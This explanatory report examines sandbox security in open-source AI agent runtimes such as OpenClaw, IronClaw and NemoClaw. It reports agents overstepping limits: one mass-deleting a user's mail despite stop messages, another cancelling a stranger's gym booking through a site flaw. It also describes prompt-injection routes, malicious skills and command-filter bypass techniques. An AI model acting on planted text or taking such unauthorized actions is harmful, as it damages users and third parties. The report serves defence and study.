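# Sandbox security of open-source AI agent runtimes with shell access

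## What an agent runtime does with a shell, and what a sandbox should protect

An agent runtime is a program that passes text to a large language model, carries out the tool calls that the model returns, and feeds the results back to the model. A tool call is a short structured request that names a tool and gives the values to run it with. One of the tools is usually a shell tool, which lets the model run the same operating-system commands that a person types into a terminal. Open-source runtimes spread quickly in early 2026, following the OpenClaw project, and people run them on their own computers, alongside their files and accounts.

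A runtime's host is the machine and user account it runs on. A command on the host can do almost anything the account's owner can do. A sandbox is a restricted environment that should limit what a command can read, change and contact. How much it limits in practice depends on which parts of the runtime run inside it and, often, on whether anyone has turned it on.

### One request, step by step

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces a harmless request through a typical runtime. The user sends a message from a phone, over a messaging service, asking the agent to document next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The gateway, which handles the runtime's incoming communication, receives the message and makes the earliest possible check, whether the sender may talk to the agent. By default, according to OpenClaw's security guide,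 a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code that expires after an hour, and the runtime does not process the message until the owner approves the code.

Next the runtime assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see on this turn. It includes standing instructions, the recent conversation, notes from long-term memory (the user's town, for instance) and descriptions of the available tools and skills. A skill is an add-on package of instructions, sometimes with code, that extends what an agent does. The context can also include text from strangers, inside a quoted message or an attachment. The runtime can wrap such text in markers that label it as untrusted, as OpenClaw does, but nothing forces the model to heed the label. OpenClaw's maintainers describe the guardrails in their standing instructions as "soft guidance only".

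The runtime then sends the context to the model. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model either replies with text or requests a tool call, which the runtime intercepts and executes. The model itself executes nothing, which is important for security because a harmful command has to pass through ordinary program code that can block it before it runs.

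For the forecast, the model first requests a weather lookup, and the runtime adds the result to the context. Suppose the model then calls the shell tool with a command that writes seven rows to a file. Several checks can take place before the command runs. A tool policy determines whether the agent has a shell tool at all. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists a hook that lets added code run before a tool call. That code can block the call, and lower-priority code cannot undo the block.

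Next, the runtime's command filter allows a command, refuses it, or asks for approval before running it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes OpenClaw's version as a three-phase pipeline that compares the command's text with a list of permitted commands, checks whether the operator has approved it, and executes it.

What a command can access depends on where it runs. In OpenClaw, a sandboxed call runs inside a Docker container, which is a group of processes that the operating system gives only a restricted view of files and the network. An unsandboxed call runs directly in the host's shell, with full access to files and processes. But a container also needs a folder to work in, and if the host shares that folder, a file written inside the container can later affect the host.

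A command inside the container may also be able to reach the control interface, which is the local service, settings file or tool that people use to configure the runtime and give it instructions. The settings behind that interface govern every other check on the path, so a command that can rewrite them doesn't need to defeat each check separately. Egress rules limit which network destinations a sandbox may contact, and so determine whether the command can send anything out.

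The tool's output then returns to the context, and the runtime calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps. The user gets a message that the spreadsheet is ready. Tool output needs checking as much as the original message does, because it may contain text written by a stranger. OpenClaw provides hooks for inspecting results and for altering them before they go into the stored transcript. The runtime may also save something from the session to long-term memory, so a sentence from a web page can return to the context days after the agent read it.

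### What is at risk, and from whom

A trust boundary is a point where a program must check its input because it has no reason to trust the sender. The phone message and the page with the forecast both cross one. The tool call does too, because the model composed it from text that may have come from anywhere, but this crossing is easier to overlook. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted and want the runtime's protections to hold even when an outsider controls the model's output.

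These boundaries are meant to protect the files on the host and also credentials, which are often more valuable because they give access to accounts elsewhere. OpenClaw keeps WhatsApp credentials and the login profiles for model providers in folders under the user's home directory. The runtime's own code and settings are also at risk. Pirch and colleagues warn that anyone who can overwrite them could gain control of the whole host. When several people message the same agent, each person's conversation also needs protection. OpenClaw stores its session transcripts on disk, where any process with access to the file system can read them.

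An outsider can cause harm through prompt injection, by planting text in a page, file or message that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. This can happen even if only the owner may message the agent, because the agent also reads mail and web pages. Malicious add-ons are another source of harm. Pirch and colleagues cite VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills in February 2026.

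An agent can cause harm even when no attacker is involved. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, reproduces the account of Summer Yue, who asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but to take no action until she gave the word. The inbox was so large that the runtime compacted the context, condensing older text to make room, and her instruction was lost. The agent began to delete her mail in bulk. Messages telling it to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the computer.

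Willison's other case, from August 2026, involves misdirected effort more than error. An OpenClaw agent had the task of getting its user into a gym class. It found that the booking site did not check who was cancelling a reservation, tested this by cancelling the place of the first person on the waiting list, and reported that its user had moved up from fourth place to third.

### Escapes, and harm within the rules

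A sandbox escape is an action that begins inside the sandbox and has an effect outside it that the configured rules forbid. Whether such an effect counts as an escape depends on the rules rather than on how much harm it does. For example, the sandbox for the forecast job might let commands read and write one folder and block all network access. If a badly written command overwrites the household accounts stored in that folder, the harm is real, but it isn't an escape because the rules allowed the write. Changing the date on a single file outside the folder is an escape even if nobody loses anything, because whatever let that change through could have let through a worse one.

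An escape points to a defect in the runtime or the container software underneath it, which developers have to fix. Harm done within the rules calls for narrower rules, which only the person who runs the agent can set. According to the published accounts, neither the deleted inbox nor the gym booking involved an escape, because the agent used access it already had. A sandbox would have protected very little of Yue's mail if the agent inside it still had the credentials to her mailbox.

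OpenClaw's maintainers similarly write that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." Their security policy therefore counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it also gets past a documented boundary.

Each kind of check misses something, so designers combine several to keep one failure from exposing the whole system. This approach is called defence in depth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier can review actions before they run, but Anthropic's documentation describes it as a control on single actions and no substitute for isolation. The shell sandbox constrains only shell commands, so Anthropic suggests that users can run it inside a container or virtual machine to isolate everything else as well. OpenAI lists a similar combination for the persistent agents it runs itself, including a trusted control plane, sandboxing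 and automatic review.

### OpenClaw and its relatives

OpenClaw's code history starts on 24 November 2025. The record that Willison extracted from the project's files shows that it began as Warelay, a command-line relay for WhatsApp, and became Clawdis in December and Clawdbot on 4 January 2026. This contradicts many accounts, including that of Suwansathit and colleagues, which say the program came out in November as Clawdbot. A trademark dispute led to the name Moltbot in late January, and OpenClaw followed within days. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and planned to hand the project to an independent foundation.

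The project had about 366,000 GitHub stars by May. At the end of August it released version 2026.8.1, which it calls 2.0. TechSpot reports that the release included more than 16,000 merged changes, roughly half of all the changes the project had ever merged. Suwansathit and colleagues described the code as of April, and Pirch and colleagues as of May, so details in either paper may no longer match the current version.

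Suwansathit and colleagues divide OpenClaw into seven parts. Adapters connect it to the messaging platforms. The Gateway authenticates every connection, queues the work and tracks pending approvals. Another part runs the loop around the model, which an outside provider usually hosts. Separate systems handle memory and plug-ins and skills, and a local process runs commands on the user's machine.

Where the Gateway runs matters most for a sandbox. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the Gateway stays on the host even when the sandbox is on, and only tool execution, such as shell commands and file edits, moves into the sandbox. Plugins that extend the Gateway run in its process, so a sandbox for tools does not confine them.

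Many imitators followed, and "claw" has become a common noun for agents that run on personal hardware, take instructions through messaging services and can schedule their own tasks. Pirch and colleagues sort the field into four types. They call OpenClaw a vanilla runtime, one that prioritizes broad functionality and ease of use. IronClaw is an example of the security type. Its developers wrote the core in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and the tools IronClaw calls directly run in a confined WebAssembly environment with a list of permitted web addresses.

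Nanobot represents the minimalistic type, with a core loop of under 6,000 lines that a person could plausibly read. Short code is easier to audit but provides no isolation by itself, and Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default. Nvidia's NemoClaw is a wrapper that leaves OpenClaw's code unchanged, places the whole agent in a container that cannot rewrite its own configuration, and filters outgoing traffic. Pirch and colleagues attacked one runtime of each type, and at least one attack succeeded against each of the four.

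The study excluded coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenCode on the grounds that they work in a more tightly controlled environment. These agents also run shell commands, and their sandboxes follow the same idea. In the sandbox described in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the user defines which files and network domains commands may access, and the operating system enforces those limits on every command and any process that command starts.

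### The default is off

OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, in its September 2026 text, states that sandboxing is off by default and that shell commands run on the Gateway's host without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Configuration*, from the same month, also gives "off" as the default sandbox mode, so the large August release did not change it. The maintainers justify this default by appealing to a trusted operator, a person the runtime assumes is entitled to do everything it can do. Each Gateway serves one such operator, who presumably does not want to confirm every command. The maintainers call the default "intentional UX" (user experience) and deny that it is a vulnerability by itself.

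That reasoning applies better to untrusted users than to untrusted text. The operator may deserve full trust while a web page the agent reads deserves none. With the sandbox off, a command that originates in the page runs with the operator's rights. The maintainers acknowledge this risk when they advise users to turn on sandboxing for any agent that handles untrusted input.

OpenClaw's sandbox has strict defaults once a user switches it on. The container has no network and a read-only system directory. Its processes run without administrator rights or special kernel privileges, and they cannot see the agent's normal working folder. The guide shipped with OpenClaw's June 2026 package calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary", but says it materially limits access to files and processes.

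When no sandbox is running, OpenClaw fails closed on commands that explicitly request one, meaning it refuses to run them. If a command doesn't specify where to run, however, the automatic setting sends it to the host. A user can therefore fully configure the container, leave the mode on "off", and have no sandbox. `openclaw security audit` checks for this mismatch, and `openclaw sandbox explain` prints where commands will run.

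Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it. If the sandbox then cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. A separate setting makes this a hard failure.

### The comparison with an operating system

Like agent runtimes, operating systems carry out requests from untrusted parties, and they have done so for decades. Pirch and colleagues base their analysis on this similarity and match the parts of the two systems as follows.

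| Agent runtime | Operating system | Common role |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | User | Untrusted actor |
| Runtime core | Kernel | Mediates access |
| Tools | System calls | Interface to functions |
| Skills | Programs | Unit of work |
| Context | Memory | Temporary storage |
| Files | Disk | Permanent storage |
| Gateway | Network | Communication |
| Timed tasks | Scheduler | Plans execution |

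The first row, in which the model takes the place of the user, is the most important. A swindler may talk a user into anything, and a good operating system protects its core whatever the user does. A runtime should likewise enforce its limits outside the model rather than rely on telling the model to behave.

An agent runtime differs from an operating system kernel in several ways, and the sandbox has to make up for some of them. A kernel enforces its rules with privileges that ordinary programs lack. In many OpenClaw-style runtimes, the code that handles model output, executes tools and controls file access all runs with the same privileges, so a command run on the host may be able to overwrite the code meant to restrain it. A container partly fixes this because the operating system's kernel enforces the container's restrictions.

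Skills resemble programs only loosely. A skill is mostly a description, and the model picks the tool calls when the skill is used, whereas a program contains its own steps. The same skill can lead to different commands each time, which makes it hard to approve in advance. The Gateway also fits poorly. The table pairs it with the network, but Pirch and colleagues also say it is the one major component without a direct counterpart, because models of operating systems usually leave out the incoming message that starts everything.

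The comparison with an operating system is weakest for the context. An operating system gives each program its own memory, and programs exchange data only through explicit channels. In all four runtimes that Pirch and colleagues examined, every tool's output goes into one shared context, so the result of the weather lookup can influence the command that writes the spreadsheet. Operating systems can also mark a region of memory as data, which prevents the processor from executing anything stored there. Language models have no dependable equivalent. They receive a forecast and an instruction as the same kind of text, and current models cannot reliably tell which to act on.

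## How untrusted text and add-on skills come to direct the shell

A language model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it processes. Special tokens mark which text came from the system, the user or a tool. Training teaches the model to give some of these sources more weight than others, but this is a learned tendency rather than an enforced rule. The model can therefore follow a sentence on a web page that looks enough like an order, despite the tokens marking its source.

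Untrusted text can sometimes forge the special tokens that mark a new turn. According to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, some servers for self-hosted models convert text that spells out a special token into the real token. A fetched page could then seem to contain a new turn from the system. OpenClaw removes the common spellings from outside content before the model receives it, but this does not stop a request written in ordinary language.

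Better models reduce the risk. OpenClaw's maintainers cite a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios, which counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. These rates are per attempt, and attackers can easily try many times. At 0.5%, 200 independent attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. The maintainers add that attackers who adapt to a defence have succeeded more than 80% of the time in published results. They recommend a strong model as the "first and cheapest layer" and hard limits to protect anything the user could not bear to lose.

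A check on the tool call cannot make up for the model's confusion, because it runs only after the model has composed the call. For example, a user might ask the agent to send the forecast spreadsheet to a colleague, and a web page might later induce the agent to send the household accounts to a stranger. Both calls name the same tool and have a valid form. A rule can compare the file name and the address with a list, but it does not receive the reason for the call.

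Suwansathit and colleagues place prompt injection above the policy layer because it makes the model issue commands that the policy permits, rather than using a flaw in the command filter to get a forbidden one through. They add a stage called context manipulation to the attack stages they take from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, because the attacker neither runs code nor breaks a check at this stage.

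### Routes into the context

OpenClaw has separate settings for who can trigger the agent and whose text the model sees. According to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, the model by default receives quoted replies, thread history and forwarded details as they arrived, even from people who aren't allowed to trigger the agent. A stricter setting keeps only text from approved senders.

The markers that label text as untrusted cover fetched web pages and the text of attached documents. Attachments need them because instructions can be hidden in an image's metadata or a document's structure, where a user is unlikely to look. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rates this threat as high in its analysis of OpenClaw.

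The Hacker News (2026) reported in June 2026 that OpenClaw put shared contacts and locations into the prompt without the markers it puts around web pages. Yohann Sillam of the security company Imperva found the gap. The code treated a contact as harmless structured data, although whoever makes a contact card chooses the name on it. The remedy is to wrap these fields in the same markers.

OpenClaw's security advisories record similar mistakes on other routes. One involved Slack, where each channel has a topic and a description. *CVE-2026-24764 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, explains that OpenClaw could include both in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above ordinary messages. The developers had assumed that a channel's topic was only a label. Version 2026.2.3 fixed the flaw.

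Another case concerned messages between an agent's sessions. GitLab's *GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645* (2026) describes how OpenClaw stored these messages as if the user had written them, with no record of their origin. When the model later read the transcript, a message from another session looked like an instruction from the user. The fix marks such messages when the runtime rebuilds the context. The copy of the advisory at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, also warns developers not to treat the "user" label alone as proof of authority.

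Folder names can also carry instructions. OpenClaw used to copy the path of its working folder into the system prompt unchanged. NVD's *CVE-2026-27001 Detail* explains that invisible control characters in a folder's name could break up the prompt's structure and make part of the name look like a separate instruction. Version 2026.2.15 strips those characters and line separators, according to *CVE-2026-27001* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. This protects the prompt's structure, but a folder name worded as an instruction still reaches the model.

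Untrusted text in a log can reach a model long after it was written. GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) describes a flaw in how the Gateway logged failed connections. The Gateway wrote details supplied by the caller into its log without cleaning them or limiting their length, and the caller did not have to log in first. If someone later asks a model to find a fault using the log, the model may act on that text. The code was written on the assumption that nothing reading the log would do so. Version 2026.2.13 fixed the flaw.

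### Sender checks and changeable names

A sender check determines whose messages can start the agent's work. OpenClaw offers pairing codes, an access list that blocks everyone not on it, an open mode that the operator must choose explicitly, and a mode that ignores all direct messages. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. By default, direct messages from all approved people enter one shared session, so the agent has one person's text in its context when it answers another.

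An access list works only if its entries identify people reliably. In a February 2026 snapshot, Suwansathit and colleagues found 35 advisories about OpenClaw's messaging channels. Thirteen arose because OpenClaw matched senders to the access list by names that the senders could change.

In Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, every account has a permanent identifier and a display name. OpenClaw checked its allowlist against both and accepted a match on either, so an entry meant for one person also admitted anyone who took that person's display name. The developers had deliberately added the name match as a convenience, and their tests confirmed that it worked. The fix removes the comparison with the display name.

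Telegram usernames are unique, but an owner can give one up and somebody else can then register it. If the old username is on the access list, a stranger could gain access without anyone editing the list. Telegram also assigns each account a number that the user cannot change, so matching on that number solves the problem. OpenClaw's developers kept their old test for usernames but reversed its expected result.

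Operators who had listed usernames can convert them with `openclaw doctor --fix`, which looks up each username's numeric ID on Telegram and rewrites the entry. OpenClaw describes the conversion as best-effort. The results are worth checking by hand because the lookup returns the username's current holder, who may not be the person the operator listed.

The account number can be trusted only if the message containing it is authentic. Platforms often deliver messages to the runtime as web requests called webhooks, and a cryptographic signature shows that a request came from the platform. Suwansathit and colleagues counted ten more advisories in which OpenClaw's adapters accepted requests without verifying them. Often the code exempted requests that appeared to come from the same machine or through a trusted relay, and the fixes remove these exemptions.

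The developers of each adapter had chosen for themselves which field identified a sender. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for this would have prevented all 13 access-list flaws. Later advisories in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, support their argument. *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) describes the same error in the Discord access list, fixed in version 2026.5.7, although Discord was already among the platforms in the February group. Another entry, *OpenClaw*, describes the error in the Slack access list.

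### Skills load with the operator's authority

The runtime does not apply a sender check to a skill, because the operator installs it. When a session starts, the runtime reads the skill's instruction file from disk and puts the raw text into the model's context. In the version that Suwansathit and colleagues examined, OpenClaw gave instructions in a stranger's published skill the same standing as the operator's own. It also did not check a signature or file hash when a skill was installed.

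A malicious skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, presented itself as a tool for financial data and told users that they first had to install a helper program. The skill had no financial function, and the helper was malware. The agent passed on the installation instructions, which users had reason to trust because they came from their own agent.

The package contained no executable code, so a marketplace scan of its contents would have found little. OpenClaw's command filter and sandbox could not stop the program because the user ran it personally. A signature check would not have helped because the attacker published the package, and a signature only shows who the publisher is and that nobody has altered the package since. The assumption that an installed skill expresses the operator's wishes was wrong here. To avoid relying on it, a runtime would have to keep third-party instructions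 separate from the operator's and give them less authority.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a "consent gap" between what users approve and what a skill does. A user approves the whole skill once, and it can then read files, download code and open network connections without asking again. The paper cites a December 2025 demonstration in which Cato CTRL, a security research group, built a skill that made animated images but could also install ransomware.

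Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025 to find out how common such problems are. They analysed the 31,132 left after removing duplicates, very short skills and non-English ones. Their detector runs a rule-based scanner and language filters over each skill. If either finds a possible problem, a language model assesses the whole skill. The detector flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1%, as having at least one vulnerability.

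In this study, "vulnerability" includes deliberate credential theft, but also careless code and habits such as not pinning a dependency's version. Only 5.2% of the skills had patterns that the researchers consider strong signs of malicious intent.

Skills that included scripts had an odds ratio of 2.12 for being vulnerable, compared with skills that contained only instructions. Odds here are the number of vulnerable skills divided by the number of sound ones. About 11.5% of the skills had scripts. If the ratio holds across the whole collection, roughly 40% of skills with scripts were vulnerable and 24% of those without, which would make skills with scripts about 1.7 times as likely to be vulnerable. The study's summary misstates the odds ratio as meaning 2.12 times as likely.

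The detector produces both false positives and false negatives. Two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand without seeing its results, and the comparison below shows how often it matched their labels.

| | Reviewers found a vulnerability | Reviewers found none |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detector flagged the skill | 52 | 8 |
| Detector passed the skill | 11 | 129 |

Of the 60 sampled skills that the detector flagged, 52 were vulnerable, a precision of 86.7%. It caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills in the sample, a recall of 82.5%. If the same rates held for the full collection, about 1,080 of the 8,126 flags were false, and the detector missed about 1,490 vulnerable skills. These errors nearly cancel, and the corrected share of vulnerable skills is about 27%, or about 26% using the rates that Liu and colleagues adjusted for their sampling method.

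The detector's errors therefore don't change the headline figure much, but a verdict on a single skill is less reliable. Roughly one flag in seven is wrong, and the detector misses about one vulnerable skill in six.

Other uncertainties affect the total more. The language model's classifications varied between runs and with the wording of its instructions, so Liu and colleagues put the true share between 23% and 30%. Half of the eight false alarms were legitimate security tools, which need access to sensitive resources, and excluding security tools lowers the share to 24.8%. But the study may understate the problem, because the crawl also found 7,353 skills whose code was no longer online, and malicious skills are probably overrepresented among them.

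The study also covers an early period, about two months after skills arrived in Claude Code, and does not include ClawHub. Neither of the two marketplaces required a security review before listing a skill. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit others thoroughly, but a thorough audit is difficult for a non-specialist. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offered more than a million skills by May 2026.

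### Whether an injection alone is a vulnerability

OpenClaw's maintainers take no action on reports of prompt injection that doesn't bypass a policy, login or sandbox. They treat instructions and content filters as ways to lower the risk of misuse, not as security boundaries. A practical argument for this position is that developers cannot patch a model so that it never follows planted text. If every successful wording counted as a vulnerability, most of the resulting advisories would have no fix.

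Researchers object that this leaves out the most likely route to harm. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a successful injection can make a policy irrelevant without triggering it. Pirch and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the model as untrusted from the start.

The guidance from OpenClaw's maintainers is to "assume the model can be manipulated" and limit the damage. An OpenClaw advisory from May 2026, reproduced by OSV (2026), states that the model "is not a trusted principal" and gives a high severity rating to a flaw in the guard meant to stop the model from changing saved settings.

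The disagreement is over configurations that have no such guard. OpenClaw's default settings require neither a sandbox nor approval, so an injection that reaches the shell bypasses no guard and does not qualify as a vulnerability. The same injection would qualify if it broke out of a sandbox. The rule therefore excludes more injections when the runtime places fewer restrictions on the model.

In practice, OpenClaw's maintainers have accepted some reports that did not involve bypassing the sandbox or login. In the advisories on Slack topics, messages between sessions and folder names, OpenClaw's own code gave outside text more authority than it should have had, which developers could fix. If a report shows only that the model can read quoted text from an unapproved sender, the maintainers treat it as a suggestion for improvement.

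This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, but it makes the list of advisories a poor guide to the risk of prompt injection. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 OpenClaw advisories up to mid-April 2026, and only 11 concerned the model's context. That share may be small partly because of the kinds of report the maintainers accept.

The researchers' assumption is the safer one for someone deciding how to run an agent, and OpenClaw's advice is consistent with it. Besides sandboxing, the maintainers suggest keeping secrets out of the agent's reach and having a separate agent without tools read untrusted material and summarize it for the main agent. A summary of a hostile page can still contain the page's instructions, so the main agent needs limits of its own. The operator also has to restrict messages between the two agents, because OpenClaw lets every agent message every other by default.

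## Command filters and approval prompts

How strict a command filter is depends on its settings. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five modes for commands on the host:

| Mode | Command on the permitted list | Any other command |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Refused | Refused |
| Allowlist | Runs | Refused |
| Ask | Runs | The runtime asks the user |
| Auto | Runs | An automated reviewer decides or passes it to the user |
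| Full | Runs | Runs |

OpenClaw's default is equivalent to "full", so the filter protects only people who have chosen a stricter mode. The host also keeps its own approval settings in a file. If these differ from the runtime's main configuration, the stricter setting applies.

### How the filter reaches a decision

Suppose the agent runs a single command line that counts the rows in the forecast spreadsheet and then deletes last week's copy. The filter splits the line and checks each part separately, so permission to count rows does not cover the deletion.

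Next, the filter works out which program each part of the command would start and looks for that program on the list. An entry can give a program's full location or only its name. In OpenClaw, a bare name now matches only a program that the shell finds in its usual folders. OSV's *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p* describes how OpenClaw's filter on Macs once accepted any program with the right name, so a different program in the working folder could run without approval.

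Most entries permit a program regardless of the options and file names that follow its name, but the operator can add a pattern that restricts them. OpenClaw also lets six simple text utilities run without an entry if they only process text that another command passes to them. The row counter can run this way unless the command makes it open the spreadsheet itself.

If a command is not on the list and the mode is "ask", the user can allow it once, allow it always or deny it. The runtime refuses the command by default if it cannot reach anyone, and an unanswered prompt expires after 30 minutes. "Allow always" saves an entry on the host with the program's location and the approved command. Later commands that match the entry run without a prompt, unless the operator has set the runtime to ask every time. Anyone who can edit these entries, directly or through the control interface, can approve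 commands in advance.

OpenClaw also has an option that permits every program named in an installed skill to run on connected machines, which lets skill developers add to the operator's list. The maintainers call this an "implicit convenience allowlist" and advise against it where strict control matters.

### Why reading the text is not enough

Before running a command, a shell joins continued lines, replaces variables with their values, expands patterns into file names, and runs nested commands to insert their output. The program it starts then interprets the options in its own way. A filter that reads only the original text has to predict all of these steps correctly.

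Suwansathit and colleagues assign 77 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories they studied to the command filter. They trace three flaws that the project fixed in late February 2026 to the shared assumption that a program can identify a command by parsing its text.

One flaw in OpenClaw's command filter, officially recorded in NVD's *CVE-2026-28460* (2026), involved line joining. A shell user can continue a command on the next line by ending the current line with a backslash. The filter treated this backslash inside double quotes as an ordinary escaped character, but the shell removed it and the line break, joining the text on either side. Fragments that looked harmless separately could therefore form a nested command that was not on the allowlist. Version 2026.2.22 treats any command with such a join as unanalysable, so the command no longer matches the allowlist. The flaw affected only installations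 that had opted into allowlist mode, according to CVELogic's *OpenClaw's system.run allowlist bypass via shell line-continuation command substitution*.

Another flaw involved BusyBox and Toybox, which each pack many small utilities, including a shell, into one file. The user selects a utility by naming it after the program. OpenClaw treated each program file as having a single function. GCVE's *GHSA-GWQP-86Q6-W47G* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that "allow always" saved the location of the whole bundle, so later commands that used the same bundle matched the saved approval, whatever they did. Version 2026.2.23 looks for the program inside the bundle and saves nothing if it cannot identify that program safely.

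OpenClaw made a similar mistake with wrappers, which are programs that start another program, for example with a time limit. According to OSV's *GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8* (2026), versions up to 2026.2.21-2 could save an approval for the wrapper instead of the program inside it. The February repair for bundles was also incomplete. GCVE's *GHSA-2CQ5-MF3V-MX44* (2026) lists every version from 2026.2.23 until 2026.4.12 as affected, because a bundle could still hide what would run. Since the April fix, OpenClaw no longer tries to interpret these bundles and refuses to tie an approval to an unsafe use of them.

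The remaining February flaw concerned shortened option names. OpenClaw let some utilities run without approval if the command used none of their forbidden options, but it checked only for the exact forbidden names. Many GNU utilities, the standard command-line tools on most Linux systems, also accept the beginning of an option's name if it matches only one option, so a forbidden option could pass the filter in shortened form. OSV's *GHSA-7977-c43c-xpwj* (2026) records the flaw for `sort`, which has an option that starts another program. Since version 2026.2.23, the filter expands shortened names before checking them and rejects unknown or ambiguous options.

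All three repairs made the filter reject cases it had previously handled by guesswork. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53831* describes a later flaw of the same kind, in which OpenClaw checked a utility's arguments before the shell had expanded them into file names. OpenClaw now makes the shell treat those arguments as literal text. This is more reliable than improving the filter's predictions, because the shell no longer performs the expansion that the filter had to predict. Paganini (2026), in *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents*, reports that the security company Adversa AI found a comparable gap in ten of the eleven agents it surveyed.

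Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a filter that works out what the shell will do with a command. This would help with quoting, wrappers and options, but much less with scripts. A command that runs a Python file may be only two words long, but what it does depends on the file, which may download more code when it runs. OpenClaw's maintainers accept this limit and recommend a sandbox or a separate machine when their approval checks cannot follow such a command.

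### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

A denylist blocks the commands on it and allows everything else. Its author has to anticipate every dangerous command and every way of writing it, because anything missed is allowed. With an allowlist, an omission usually causes only an interruption or a refused command.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub. Researchers had a language model propose ways around each list, then ran the proposals in a sandbox to see which worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. The test measured how well the lists withstood a deliberate search for gaps, so a list that failed may still stop the ordinary form of a command, which is often the form an accidental command takes.

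An allowlist fails closed only if every check it relies on does too. All three February flaws affected OpenClaw's allowlist mode, and in each case the code treated something unrecognized as harmless, whether a line join, a bundle of programs or an abbreviated option. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.23* accordingly classifies the program-bundle flaw as "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", even though the user had set up an allowlist.

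Broad entries also weaken a list of permitted commands. An entry for Python permits any Python code. OpenClaw has a strict setting that still requires approval for code written directly into the command, but the operator has to turn it on. Anthropic's Claude Code has an automatic mode that disables rules permitting a whole shell or interpreter. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the mode's list of such rules "will inevitably be incomplete".

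### Between approval and execution

A user or filter approves a command as it is at the time of the check. If the command can change before it runs, a different command may run under that approval. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and similar races affect checks on files.

SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53822* describes a case in OpenClaw where the filter checked one copy of a command's arguments, but the code that ran the command built another copy independently. The two could differ even if no one edited the command between the check and execution. Version 2026.5.18 freezes the approved copy, passes it on for execution, and rejects the command if the copies do not match.

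For commands on connected machines, OpenClaw also ties an approval to the working folder, the agent and the session. The approval becomes invalid if any of these changes after the request. When the command runs a script, OpenClaw tries to tie the approval to the script's contents and refuses to run it if they have changed. It also refuses if it cannot identify exactly one file for the approval. The maintainers describe this protection as best-effort, because a script can load other files that the check does not cover.

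A prompt can also come too late. Rashidi cites a flaw in Claude Code, fixed in version 1.0.111, that let code from an untrusted project run before the user had answered the prompt asking whether to trust it.

### How people answer prompts

A prompt adds human judgement only if the person can tell what the command will do and takes the time to find out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. A typical prompt shows the command, and the user has to work out how it will affect files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds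 that technical users can often judge a raw command but other users typically cannot.

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate in March 2026, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. An attentive user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless, so these rates do not prove that people have stopped reading them. The same users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they do object when asked about the work itself, although rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to steer the agent.

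Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence about users' attention to approval prompts. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic mode, in which a language model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

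Human review added very little to the automated check. Testers stopped only six commands that the automatic mode had allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The remaining 110 commands got past both.

Anthropic ran this study to justify changing a default in its own product, and the conditions may have made the testers less careful. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. People may take more care with their own projects, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often they would catch a dangerous command there. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the fall in refusals over a session, since it was the same throughout. The fall is also consistent with older research, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less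 attention to warnings as they see more of them.

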